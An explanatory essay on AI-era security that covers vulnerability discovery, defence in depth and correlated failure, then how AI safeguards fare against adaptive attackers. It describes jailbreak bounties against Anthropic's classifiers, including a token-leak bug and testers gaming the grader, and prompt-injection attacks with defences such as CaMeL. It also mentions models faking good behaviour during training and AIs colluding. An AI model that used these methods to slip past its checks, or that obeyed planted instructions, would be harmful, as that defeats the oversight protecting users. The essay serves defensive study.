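Suppose AI multiplies Paddy's and Brian's hours by the same factor, k. Brian searches first and fixes everything he finds, and then Paddy starts. Brian leaves a share e^(−k/100) of the bugs, and Paddy would have found k bugs if Brian had left them all, so he can expect to find

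k × e^(−k/100).

With no AI, this is about one. If both search ten times as hard, Paddy finds nine, and at a hundred times he finds 37. The number then falls to 0.05 at a thousand times, so he will probably find nothing. On Anderson's assumptions, better tools for everyone help the attacker a great deal at first but later defeat him, so Holley and Rescorla could both be right about different years.

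But Anderson made every bug equally hard to find, and real bugs vary enormously. Suppose instead that the million bugs range from some that take 1,000 hours to find to some that take 10^15, with about 83,000 in each factor of ten. After T hours, Brian has found nearly all the bugs that take much less than T hours and few of those that take much more. To get the rate at which a new searcher finds the remaining bugs, we multiply each bug's rate of discovery by the chance that Brian missed it, then add up the results. The total is about 36,000/T bugs an hour, so after Brian's 10 million hours, Paddy will find about 3.6 bugs in 1,000 hours.

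If both now search k times as hard, Paddy has k times as many hours but finds bugs at a rate k times lower. These changes cancel, so he still finds 3.6 bugs whatever k is. Each increase in search power removes the bugs already within reach and brings harder ones within reach of both. In this version a shared improvement helps neither of them, and Brian gets ahead only by searching more relative to Paddy. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the new Firefox flaws fit this version better than Anderson's, since people had already searched both products extensively. A few famous cases can't settle which version is right, though. Counting the new flaws each successive AI model finds in the same fully patched program would give better evidence.

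Both calculations also keep Brian's advantage of 10,000 to one, which he had because a government backed him. Rescorla points out that many important open-source projects have very small budgets and can't give priority to security. For them, AI may help attackers more than defenders, because attackers can afford more of it. Some well-funded searchers also keep the flaws they find secret. Ross Anderson imagined the head of a US intelligence agency whose staff discover a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and the agency gets credit only for the spying.

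Developers can also add bugs as fast as they remove them. Both versions of the model assume a fixed stock of bugs, but a product that gains new code every week never reaches the last row of the table. This is one reason Rescorla is interested in using AI to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages such as Rust, though he warns that engineers can't easily review so much new code.

### From a patch to a protected computer

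In the model, a bug disappears as soon as Brian finds it. In reality a developer has to write the patch, other companies may have to build it into their products, and the owner of each computer or phone has to install it.

Beer (2022), a member of Google's Project Zero, described a case where the second step failed. The team had reported flaws in the software for Mali graphics chips, which many Android phones use, and the supplier had fixed them. When Beer wrote, the fixes had still not reached phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. By then, anyone could study the repaired code to find the flaws in the old version. Google found the same problem more widely in 2022. Attackers didn't always need a zero-day, because flaws with a published fix worked just as well on devices that hadn't received it.

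Faster searching makes this delay more important. Searching for 10 million hours a year, Brian takes 100 years on average to find any given one of Anderson's bugs, so it hardly matters whether users take a week or three months to install the patch. If AI makes him a thousand times faster, he finds it in about five weeks, and a three-month delay then accounts for most of the time users are exposed.

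If Epoch AI is right that AI's clearest gain is in exploiting flaws, the delay in installing patches also becomes more dangerous. Turning a published patch into a working attack used to take a skilled person some time, which gave users who were slow to update a little protection. An AI that can do it in hours removes that protection, even if it never finds a new flaw.

Defenders can respond by distributing patches before the flaws become public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first for this reason, so Mozilla could repair Firefox before most attackers had a comparable tool. This approach suits browsers because they usually update themselves within days. Hospitals and power or water companies often can't interrupt their machines so easily, and Rescorla notes that many operators of critical systems lack money and staff. He wants governments to help these operators first,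 along with widely used open-source projects.

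## Do more layers of defence help?

An operator who can't install patches quickly can put more barriers in front of the unpatched machine. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means arranging several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't break the whole system. How much the extra layers help depends mostly on whether one cause can defeat several at once.

### Seven keys on one disk

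In the dialogue on MIRI's site, Coral asks why Amber should stop at one hidden key. Amber could encrypt that key too, hide the new key somewhere else, and repeat this until she had seven keys. Amber says this feels silly but can't explain why.

Seven keys look very secure under the usual calculation, which assumes that a thief's chances of finding each key are independent. If she finds each key with probability p, she finds all k keys with probability p^k. With seven keys and p at 10%, her chance is one in ten million.

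But all seven hiding places depend on the file system, the part of the operating system that decides which programs may open which files, and a thief who reads the disk directly bypasses it. Engineers call this a **common-cause failure**, a single event that defeats several protections together. If it happens with probability c, the whole arrangement fails with probability

c + (1 − c) × p^k,

which is never less than c. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, applies the same reasoning to a pair of barriers and concludes that even a fairly small common cause can dominate the total. The table shows the effect for p = 10%.

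| Keys | Chance of failure if independent | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.00% |

A designer who goes from two keys to seven expects a 100,000-fold improvement and gets roughly a twofold one.

She may also make things worse. Each hiding place needs its own code, and Coral suggests that the code for the fourth key might contain a bug that lets her read the disk. If every added layer has a 0.3% chance of containing such a bug, and there is no other common cause of failure, two layers fail 1.6% of the time and three fail 1.0% of the time. Each layer after the third adds more risk than it removes, and seven layers fail 2.1% of the time.

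### Twenty amateur ciphers

Coral makes a similar claim about encryption. Somebody who doesn't understand cryptography invents twenty codes and applies them in sequence, thinking that they can't all be breakable. Coral expects an intern at the NSA to crack the result in an afternoon.

If the codes are all versions of Fast XOR, simple algebra supports her. Encrypting a message M with the repeating key K₁ and then with K₂ gives

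(M ⊕ K₁) ⊕ K₂ = M ⊕ (K₁ ⊕ K₂),

where ⊕ stands for XOR. If the two keys have the same length, K₁ ⊕ K₂ is just another repeating key of that length. Twenty layers with seven-letter keys are therefore equal to one layer with one seven-letter key. The inventor may think he has 20 × 56 = 1,120 bits of secret, but the attacker needs only the 56 bits of the combined key, and seven correctly guessed letters of the message reveal them. If he used the same password for all twenty layers, they would cancel in pairs and leave the file unencrypted.

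Keys of different lengths help less than one might hope. The combined key may not repeat for millions of letters, but each letter of the text the attacker knows still gives her a simple equation about the twenty keys. If she knows an unbroken run of text as long as all the keys combined, she can work out the rest of the text.

Twenty amateur ciphers needn't all be XOR, though, and cryptographers have proved more encouraging results about stacking. In 1985 Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich published a proof that a cascade, meaning several ciphers applied in turn with independent keys, is at least as hard to break as any cipher in it. Someone who can break a pair of ciphers can also break either one alone, by adding the other herself with a key she chooses and then using her method on the pair.

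Maurer and Massey (1993) showed in *Cascade Ciphers* that this proof holds only if the attacker can't exploit knowledge of which messages are likely, though most successful codebreakers have done so. Their counterexample uses an alphabet of four letters and a sender who only ever sends A or B. Cipher C₁ turns A into C and B into D whatever its key, so it hides nothing. Cipher C₂ turns A and B into C and D in an order that depends on a random key, so by itself it hides the message perfectly. But C₂ always turns C into A and D into B. If the sender applies C₁ and then C₂, A becomes C and then A again, B becomes D and then B again, and the attacker can read the message.

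Maurer and Massey proved that, in the general case, a cascade is at least as hard to break as the cipher applied first. If the order of the ciphers makes no difference, any of them can count as the first, so the cascade is at least as strong as the strongest. Order makes no difference for ciphers that XOR the message with a stream of key bits, including Fast XOR. This guarantee doesn't help the amateur, because the strongest of twenty weak ciphers is still weak. It also doesn't cover Arbital's example of the Enigma reflector, because the reflector in effect used the same key twice.

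Encrypting a message a second time, even with another good cipher, can add little security. Suppose each key has 56 bits and the attacker knows one message and its encrypted form. She can encrypt the message with all 2^56 possible first keys, decrypt the encrypted form with all 2^56 possible second keys, and look for a match between the two sets of results. This takes about 2^57 steps, rather than the 2^112 needed to try every pair of keys, but it requires a vast amount of storage. Gazi and Maurer (2009), in *Cascade Encryption Revisited*, describe the gain from double encryption as marginal. They credit Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway with showing that triple encryption is significantly stronger, at least for idealised ciphers.

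Experts also stack ciphers, but they choose components that rest on different mathematical problems. An attacker then has to solve all of them, and nobody needs to know which component is the strong one. Maurer and Massey recommended combining a few key-stream generators in this way, and cryptographers recommended similar hybrids in 2026.

### A main wall, or no trusted layer

Coral accepts some redundancy. She would keep a second line of defence behind hashed passwords, and she says two true assumptions are better than one false one. She objects to "a series of weaker fences" with nothing solid among them. She wants a main defence that the designer expects to hold by itself, and would add others behind it only if they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack.

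Nuclear engineers try to plan for the failure of every layer of defence. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, describes five levels. Conservative design and careful construction keep the plant close to normal operation. If that fails, control systems detect and correct the problem. Safety systems then deal with the accidents the designers planned for, and further measures limit any that go beyond the plan. Finally, emergency teams protect people outside the plant. The advisers put prevention first because a damaged plant's behaviour is harder to predict. They also warn that having several layers doesn't justify running the plant with one missing.

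They call the independence of these levels a "key element" and don't assume the levels will be independent by default. A fire, for example, can start an accident and also destroy the equipment needed to control it. Designers therefore divide the plant into fire zones and physically separate the duplicate safety systems. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* adds that two protective channels are less likely to fail together if they measure different physical quantities or use different power supplies.

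At Fukushima in 2011, the layers weren't separated well enough. The earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's engineered systems held up remarkably well under loads far beyond their design. But its designers had applied defence in depth in a rudimentary way, partly by checking that the plant could survive any single failure. The tsunami overwhelmed the plant by causing several failures at once.

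The engineers' view is closer to Coral's than it first appears. The IAEA's advisers admit that independent levels of defence aren't feasible for some events, such as the sudden failure of the steel vessel around the reactor core. In these cases the engineers in effect rely on a main wall, and they try to make sure it holds by requiring careful choice of materials, regular inspection and extra margins of strength.

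The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) repeats a 1996 warning that values much smaller than the targets for new plants would be difficult to validate. Those targets were at most one case of severe core damage in 100,000 years of a plant's operation and a tenth as many major releases. Multiplying in the failure probabilities of more layers gives a smaller value, but that value is reliable only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Shared equipment can undermine that independence, and the 2024 report notes that small reactors on one site may share a control room or a cooling pool.

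An attacker makes c harder to estimate because she looks for a flaw that bypasses every layer. Against her, c is closer to the chance that such a flaw exists and somebody can find it.

The real disagreement is about systems for which nobody knows how to build a main defence. A designer who follows Coral's advice then has no finished defence, while one who follows the nuclear approach can at least try combining imperfect defences, provided that they fail for different reasons.

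### Programs written apart

Having separate people do the same job does not guarantee that their work will fail for different reasons. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working independently, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on the same million random inputs, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

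The students had made some of the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The students came from two universities, but every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs written by AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometric error, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

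Even so, redundancy helped. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once per million. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, but it was very good at removing mistakes that only one program made, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419 times.

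### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers mostly follow the nuclear engineers in layering defences. The November safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) accepts that all current techniques for managing AI risk are flawed but says that layering them can give much stronger protection. Whether it does depends on how far the techniques' flaws overlap.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to find out. They listed seven conditions that might defeat an alignment technique and judged, from how each of seven techniques works and from earlier research, which conditions would threaten it. The table gives their judgements for five of the techniques:

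- **Human feedback** trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** has another AI do the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.

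| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback; weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | safe | safe | unclear | safe |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe |
| The AI learns early to fake good behaviour | at risk | at risk | safe | at risk |
| AIs collude | safe | at risk | at risk | safe |
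| Training on a narrow bad task spreads bad behaviour | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | at risk | at risk | at risk | safe |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. Dung and Mai think this is because all three build on the same standard training method and take few extra resources. They conclude that relying on these three together carries high risk. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only the last condition clearly threatens both.

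That combination provides less depth than it seems to. The pair covers more kinds of failure than either technique does alone, but in five of the seven conditions exactly one of the two is safe, so it would have to work without a backup.

The other two techniques, iterated amplification and Scientist AI, share fewer weaknesses but cost more. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs and uses the results to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table and discussion are inconsistent in places about both techniques and about representation engineering.

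Dung and Mai's method also can't show how large c is. "At risk" means only that a technique has a real chance of failing under some condition, and two techniques may each have that chance without failing together. They deliberately chose conditions that might affect many techniques, so the overlap looks larger than it would if they had included weaknesses specific to each technique.

Their advice on research priorities doesn't depend on the details. They argue that a less reliable technique is often worth more if it fails for different reasons than the existing one. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time. Adding another that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the combined failure rate at 10%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, reduces it to 3%.

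Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect in a related setting, the checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions. One check was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Out of 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, the patterns missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%. Adding more patterns reduced the list's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through.

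Using judges from different companies may not solve this. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities grow, which is a particular worry if AI writes, defends and tests the same program.

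The same problem can affect the evidence that a system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if AI agents do much of the research, their papers may share errors from common training, the biases of human reviewers or standard methods. Ten such papers in favour of a technique could provide little more evidence than one. Somebody could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter, but would then have to trust its choice.

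Yang's patterns and judges were tested on a fixed set of actions, which nobody was rewriting to get past them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on a language model, using attacks designed around each one. They couldn't show that any two safeguards failed more independently than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model.

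## How have AI defences fared against attackers who adapt?

Alotaibi and Ahmed designed each attack for the safeguard it had to get past. This is an **adaptive evaluation**, in which the tester acts as an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. It gives much better evidence than testing against a fixed set of old attacks, because a developer can block all of those without fixing the flaw they exploit. Most AI defences have failed adaptive evaluations, though some recent defences have made attacks considerably harder.

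### Pictures that fool a classifier

The first long record of failure comes from programs that label pictures. In 2013, researchers reported that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Others soon proposed defences against these altered pictures, called **adversarial examples**, and usually showed that the standard attacks no longer worked.

The standard attacks search for altered pictures that the network will mislabel, guided by the gradient, which measures how each small change to a picture would affect the network's answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the gradient. The network still mislabelled some altered pictures,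 but the standard attacks could no longer find them. The paper's new attacks, designed to work around the disruption, beat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

By 2020 designers knew to test their defences against adaptive attackers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences and got past all of them, although the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. The designers had missed weaknesses in their own work, as Philip Zimmermann had with the cipher he designed in college.

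None of the nine defences from 2018 had a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer. An attacker can't get round a correct certificate by adapting, but she may be able to make a larger change or a different kind.

### Nine rounds of Go

A robust AI seemed easier to build for the board game Go, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves.

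The attacking program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by capturing a large ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, yet it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. One of the paper's authors learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

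*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied three ways of removing the blind spot. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, starts a small share of the program's practice games from positions that show the attack. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design caused the blind spot.

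They then trained new attackers against each program. These attackers could query the program to see how it would respond to any position, but they couldn't see its weights. In the table, visits measure how much a program searches before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Games lost to attacks already known | Games lost to newly trained attackers |
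|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | none | 91% (512 visits), 65% (4,096 visits); later version, 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine-round arms race | a few per cent | 81% (512 visits), 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The attacker that won 91% of its games exploited an unrelated mistake, but the others all used new versions of the ring. Human players find these versions about equally easy to handle, but the programs had learned to defend only against the shapes they had trained against. The first two defences were therefore like the Internet Explorer patches that stopped one exploit but not similar ones.

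A redesign removes a bug class only if the designer has found its cause. The vision transformer was an attempt at this deeper kind of fix. KataGo's developer had suggested that networks like KataGo's judge a group of stones from local patterns, which would explain why they fail on large rings. If that were the cause, a different kind of network might have avoided the whole bug class. The vision transformer was still vulnerable, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is how these programs learn, by playing against copies of themselves.

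The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the arms-race program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to the practice games, and the researchers responded by training the attacker that beat the May version 56% of the time.

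Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist the attacks they found. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program could become robust by training against a large enough collection of attacks, if somebody finds a faster way to generate them.

The experiment also favoured the attackers, because each program stayed fixed while they trained against it. A defender who kept updating the program might do better, and companies that run language models on their own servers can make such updates.

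### A filter on each side of the model

Early results for language models resemble those for images. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest evidence on the other side. They guard against **jailbreaks**, inputs that get a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers write a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example questions and answers for each item, and software then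 translates them, rephrases them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks.

Two classifiers learn from these examples. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it, so that it can stop the reply partway.

To test a prototype, Anthropic recruited outsiders through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a **universal jailbreak**, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

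But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that refused everything would have passed the same test, so the result is weak evidence of how a usable product would perform.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. On a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of about 19 conversations that could be due to chance. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Some of the jailbreak attempts were designed to get past classifiers, but the set was fixed, so nobody revised the attempts that failed.

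In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its web page about the project, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. No one succeeded in the first five days. Over the last two, four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

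The rules helped the attackers in two ways. The attackers learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use it could have watched for people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those people found.

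### What counts as a break

Willison was disappointed that the bounty asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

The bounty results partly support him. By the half-detail standard, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions. Four reports answered even the hardest question, so someone with all the reports could have put together answers to all ten.

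Anthropic chose the stricter goal because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker gets a detailed answer about each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of twenty steps is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. A universal jailbreak would invalidate this calculation, because the same method works on every step. Attackers could also improve their odds by pooling their partial methods.

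The reports may also overstate how much help the testers got. Many high-scoring answers were long and full of loosely related technical detail, which matched enough items on the grader's checklist to earn those scores. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the testers had targeted the grading, which was the weakest part of the experiment.

One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a programming error. After the classifier detected a problem, the surrounding code kept sending the user up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words). The builder in Arbital's fortress example overlooked a similar leak.

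### The 2026 version

The first design also had a structural weakness. Its output classifier read the reply without the question, so it could miss a reply whose harmful meaning was clear only when read with the question. Anthropic switched to an **exchange classifier**, which reads the two together (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The defence therefore no longer depends on the assumption that each half of a conversation can be judged alone, as it would have if Anthropic had only trained the old classifier on each new trick of this kind.

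The exchange classifier was expensive, so the researchers put a cheap check in front of it. A **linear probe** takes the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds them up to give a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

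z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The probe and the classifier also make more independent errors than two ordinary classifiers do, which reduces the risk of common-cause failure.

The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and as universal if it got answers to all eight. Cost is the computing the filters use, with the older system set at 100.

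| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs much less than the older one. According to Anthropic, it adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it is estimated from so few successful attacks. If the final system had been as weak as the older one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

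Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests. That compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. In the newer paper's measurements, the older system refused 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. Still, the final system refuses only about one harmless request in 2,000, far below the earlier 44%.

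A bug bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Paid testers made 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without finding one. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. Testers also found none in the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours, which shows only that it resisted those testers for that long.

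Methods that get past a defence may also make the model's answers worse. When the researchers asked a model hard science questions using two of the methods that had beaten the older classifiers, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggested that someone could find a method that harmed the answers less.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

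Government testers have been more successful than the bounty hunters. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For questions about biological misuse, AISI's experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

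AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much work each developer put into safeguards. In one public competition, capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness between models. Developers therefore can't count on a more capable model to be harder to fool, which matches what happened in Go.

A seven-hour delay won't stop a well-funded team of experts, but it may stop a novice, who would probably take much longer. It also gives a developer who is watching some time to notice the attempts. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the best models give society time to prepare before similar abilities become cheap and widespread. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer little of this protection, because users can remove the filters and developers can't fix copies that have already been downloaded.

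By June 2026 a jailbreak could have political consequences. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June after an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours, which SecurityWeek says produced no universal jailbreak. Three days later the US government placed export controls on the model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) connects the controls to a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. The controls ended on 30 June.

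People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. A researcher said he had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gave examples. According to Kovacs, Anthropic replied that some of the text hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already available in public. Anthropic has since drafted a scale of jailbreak severity with partners from Project Glasswing. This partly addresses Willison's complaint, because a scale can record partial failures.

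### Instructions in someone else's text

In prompt injection, the attacker plants requests in material that a model reads for someone else, rather than typing them to the model directly as a jailbreaker does. Rescorla mentions a 2025 search that found 18 research papers posted online with hidden requests for favourable reviews, meant for any AI that might be reviewing them.

The model receives the user's instructions and the document as one stream of text. Markers separate the parts, but the model may still follow an instruction in the document. Output encoding protects web pages, but no similar defence is available here because any sentence can be an instruction.

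OpenAI has responded by continually searching for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. In December 2025 it described an automated attacker, a language model that learns by trial and error which planted texts make the agent misbehave. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the attacks it finds, strengthens the filters and monitoring around the agent, and then runs the attacker again. The company compared prompt injection to scams and said the problem would probably never be fully solved.

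The nine-round arms race in Go followed much the same plan, and the Go programs kept losing to variants that their training partners had missed. OpenAI has the advantage of being able to continue after release and learn from real attacks. As with Brian and Paddy, its success depends on how often its own attacker finds the same weaknesses as outsiders do.

### One email, step by step

Other researchers start by assuming that the model will sometimes obey planted text. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which arranges the software around the model so that text from strangers can't determine what the agent does.

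Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that will fetch the notes, extract an address and a file name, fetch the file, and email it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
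3. A second model reads the notes and returns the address and the file name. This model has no tools, so it can't send or fetch anything. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the notes.
4. The interpreter fetches the file, which gets a label of its own.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a file to go only to people who already have access to it. If the check fails, the interpreter stops or asks the user.

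Suppose someone has added a line to the notes that instructs the agent to forward the user's whole inbox. The line may influence the second model, but that model can't open the inbox or send email. The planning model never receives the line, and the program it wrote contains no step that forwards an inbox.

The planted line could still make the second model return a stranger's address in place of Bob's. The program would then try to send the stranger the file, and the policy would have to stop it. A strict policy would, because the stranger doesn't have access to the file.

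CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the program, and that labelled data can't go where the policies forbid. The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the planted text doesn't help the attacker. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and personal errands, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

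*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why a conventional sandbox, which limits the programs and network connections an agent may use, offers less protection than CaMeL. If the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can make the agent put secrets into a plausible message and send it. CaMeL checks where the contents of each message came from. It also requires no change to the model, which suits companies that rent one.

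### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only actions, but much of what people want from an AI is text. A model has to read an email to summarise it, and a line planted in the email can distort the summary. Rescorla calls defences of this type a partial solution for that reason. They can stop an agent from leaking a calendar, but an instruction planted in a bad paper can still make the agent praise it.

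Some tasks also can't be planned in advance. If the user says "do whatever Bob's email asks", the planning model can't write the program until something has read the email, and letting the email determine the steps would bring back the original problem.

CaMeL's security also depends on its interpreter and policies. Its programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that several of the language's features make it hard to check in advance where data can flow. Someone also has to write a policy for each tool. A loose policy lets data out, while a strict one asks for permission so often that the user approves everything without reading it. Even if the data itself never leaves, an outsider may learn something from which steps the program takes, much as the builder's attacker learned from the timing of each "Nope".

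The table sets the two responses side by side.

| | OpenAI's training loop | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| What has to hold | The agent or a filter resists the planted text | The interpreter and policies are correct |
| A new kind of planted text | May work until OpenAI finds it | Can't add an action |
| A planted line that distorts a summary | Training may help | No protection |
| Errands that depend on what a stranger wrote | Possible, with some risk | Often impossible to plan safely |

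OpenAI's loop is closer to ordinary paranoia and CaMeL to deep security, but a company could combine them by using a model trained in OpenAI's loop as CaMeL's second model. This would reduce the distorted summaries that CaMeL's design can't prevent.

### Planning for a model that misbehaves

Experienced security people have mostly given up on finding a complete fix for prompt injection inside the model. In a draft dated July 2026, Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to defend robustly against it, despite a large body of research. He recommends treating the model as though it were as malicious as possible, so that the harm it can do depends mainly on the tools its owner has given it.

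He cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for the view that a robust defence may be infeasible with current language models. In December 2025 the centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data separately. The centre warned that language models don't separate the two, and advised designers to limit the damage a model can cause if it follows injected instructions.

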